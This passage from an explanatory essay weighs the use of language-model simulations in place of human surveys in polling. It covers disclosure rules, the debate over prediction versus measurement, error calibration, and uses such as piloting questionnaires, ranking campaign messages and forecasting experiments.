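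British pollsters have already had to consider how such rules apply to a model. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) combines a large survey with population data to estimate opinion in each constituency. After a general election in which most press questions were about MRP, the president of the British Polling Council noted that its rules barely covered the method, and members agreed to set up a working party. MRP starts from a survey of people, so the rules would be even harder to apply to a simulation that doesn't use one.

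All these bodies concentrate on disclosure, which can stop a simulation from passing as a survey but can't show how wrong the simulation is likely to be. AAPOR expects its rules to change, and it has dropped the fixed five-year cycle for reviewing its code because AI is developing so quickly (AAPOR, 2026).

### Prediction or measurement

Better disclosure would not satisfy critics who think that simulations produce the wrong kind of evidence. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), the campaign consultant Allen Porter gives the example of a campaign manager who asks an AI model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate and gets a plausible answer within minutes. Porter grants that the answer may be right but objects that "no voter actually gave it."

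The difference matters most when opinion changes. Suppose young Black men who voted for Trump turn against him. A pollster who reaches enough of them will find out, even if nobody expected it. A model can only infer the change from what it learned in training or from news in the prompt, and both may lack information about such a small group.

Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes a forecast, which predicts a quantity nobody has observed yet, from a measurement, which has to correspond to something that already exists. The number of ballots a candidate receives is a hard fact, and anyone may predict it by any method, even without talking to voters. The percentage of people who "trust nurses" is much vaguer, and Recht thinks researchers have never settled what a survey of it measures. He considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disputes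 about silicon sampling are almost entirely about measurement.

This argument also casts doubt on polls. Pollsters rely on models to correct for the people they can't reach, and Recht asks why anyone should assume that an online panel is right when a simulation disagrees with it. But a poll's answers still come from people, and a critic can question how the pollster selected or weighted them, whereas a critic of a simulation can only question the model.

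Defenders reply that a prediction is useful if its error is known. People rely on weather forecasts, even though these don't measure tomorrow's weather, because forecasters have checked thousands of earlier ones. Suppose a simulation puts support for a policy at 58 percent. If its errors on similar questions follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 7 points, the chance that a majority actually supports the policy is about 87 percent. With a standard deviation of 14 points, it is about 72 percent. Either probability could help someone make a decision, but calculating it requires a record of past errors.

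How accurate a simulation appears depends heavily on how researchers measure its error. The London School of Economics led a study, with support from the simulation firm Electric Twin, that surveyed 7,755 people through seven sampling services. The simulated results fell within the range of the human ones, according to Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study*. This test is lenient because the services, which included opt-in panels and recruitment through Facebook and Instagram, may each have a house effect that could widen the range. Adding an eighth service could widen it further but could not narrow it. If the human results ran from 41 to 55 percent, a simulation could be 10 points off and still fall inside the range.

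The defenders' reply is convincing when the questions resemble ones researchers have already checked and the model hasn't changed since. It fails for a new subject or a new model version, because the errors found in earlier checks may no longer apply. The critics are right that a simulation is not a measurement, but a good simulation can still be more accurate than a bad poll.

### Four uses

Piloting a questionnaire is the least demanding use of a simulation. Before paying for interviews, a researcher can have a model fill in the questionnaire hundreds of times to find questions that lead nowhere, missing answer options and confusing wording. Rothschild and colleagues consider simulated responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI in surveys, but they see this kind of testing as one of the safer applications. A person can check every problem the model finds, and any political lean in its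 answers hardly matters.

The main risk of piloting a questionnaire on a model is that it will miss problems, because it doesn't get bored or misread questions the way people do. A researcher can estimate how many problems it misses by planting a few known mistakes and counting how many it catches. Running models from several developers helps because one may catch problems that another misses. Researchers should not use the pilot to set the sample size, however, because simulated respondents vary too little.

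A model with a house effect can also be used to rank messages, provided its lean is the same for every message. The value of the ranking depends on the correlation between predicted and real effects. Suppose a campaign has ten messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The best one will beat the average by about 3.1 points. Choosing the message with the highest predicted effect gains 2.6 points over the average if the correlation is 0.85, but only 1.5 points if it is 0.5. The lower correlation may be more realistic, because the high correlations come from comparing very different experiments, and ten messages about one policy are harder to tell apart. A sensible campaign would run models from several developers, keep the messages that rank well on most of them, and test those on people.

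A useful forecast of an experiment must predict the size of the effects as well as their ranking. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and the sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who used these forecasts to choose a sample size would therefore recruit about a quarter of the people needed. Halving the forecasts would fix this for GPT-4, but another model needs its own correction, estimated from experiments that were not in its training data.

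The evidence for using language models to forecast experimental results is improving. Recht reports that Eva Vivalt found them surprisingly accurate at predicting economics trials published in 2026. Forecasts are also easy to check against the eventual results. Researchers should register them beforehand and compare them with a simple baseline, such as the average effect in earlier experiments.

Simulations are least suited to producing polls for publication, because any lean in the model directly shifts the published percentage, and often no human result exists to reveal the error. Aaru's simulation put trust in physicians at 52.6 percent. If its errors had a standard deviation of 7 points, the chance that a majority of Americans trusted their physicians would be about 64 percent. A simulation firm could honestly publish that as a forecast, along with the name of the model, the results from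 other developers' models and its record on similar questions, but it would need to survey Americans before reporting that most of them trust their doctors.
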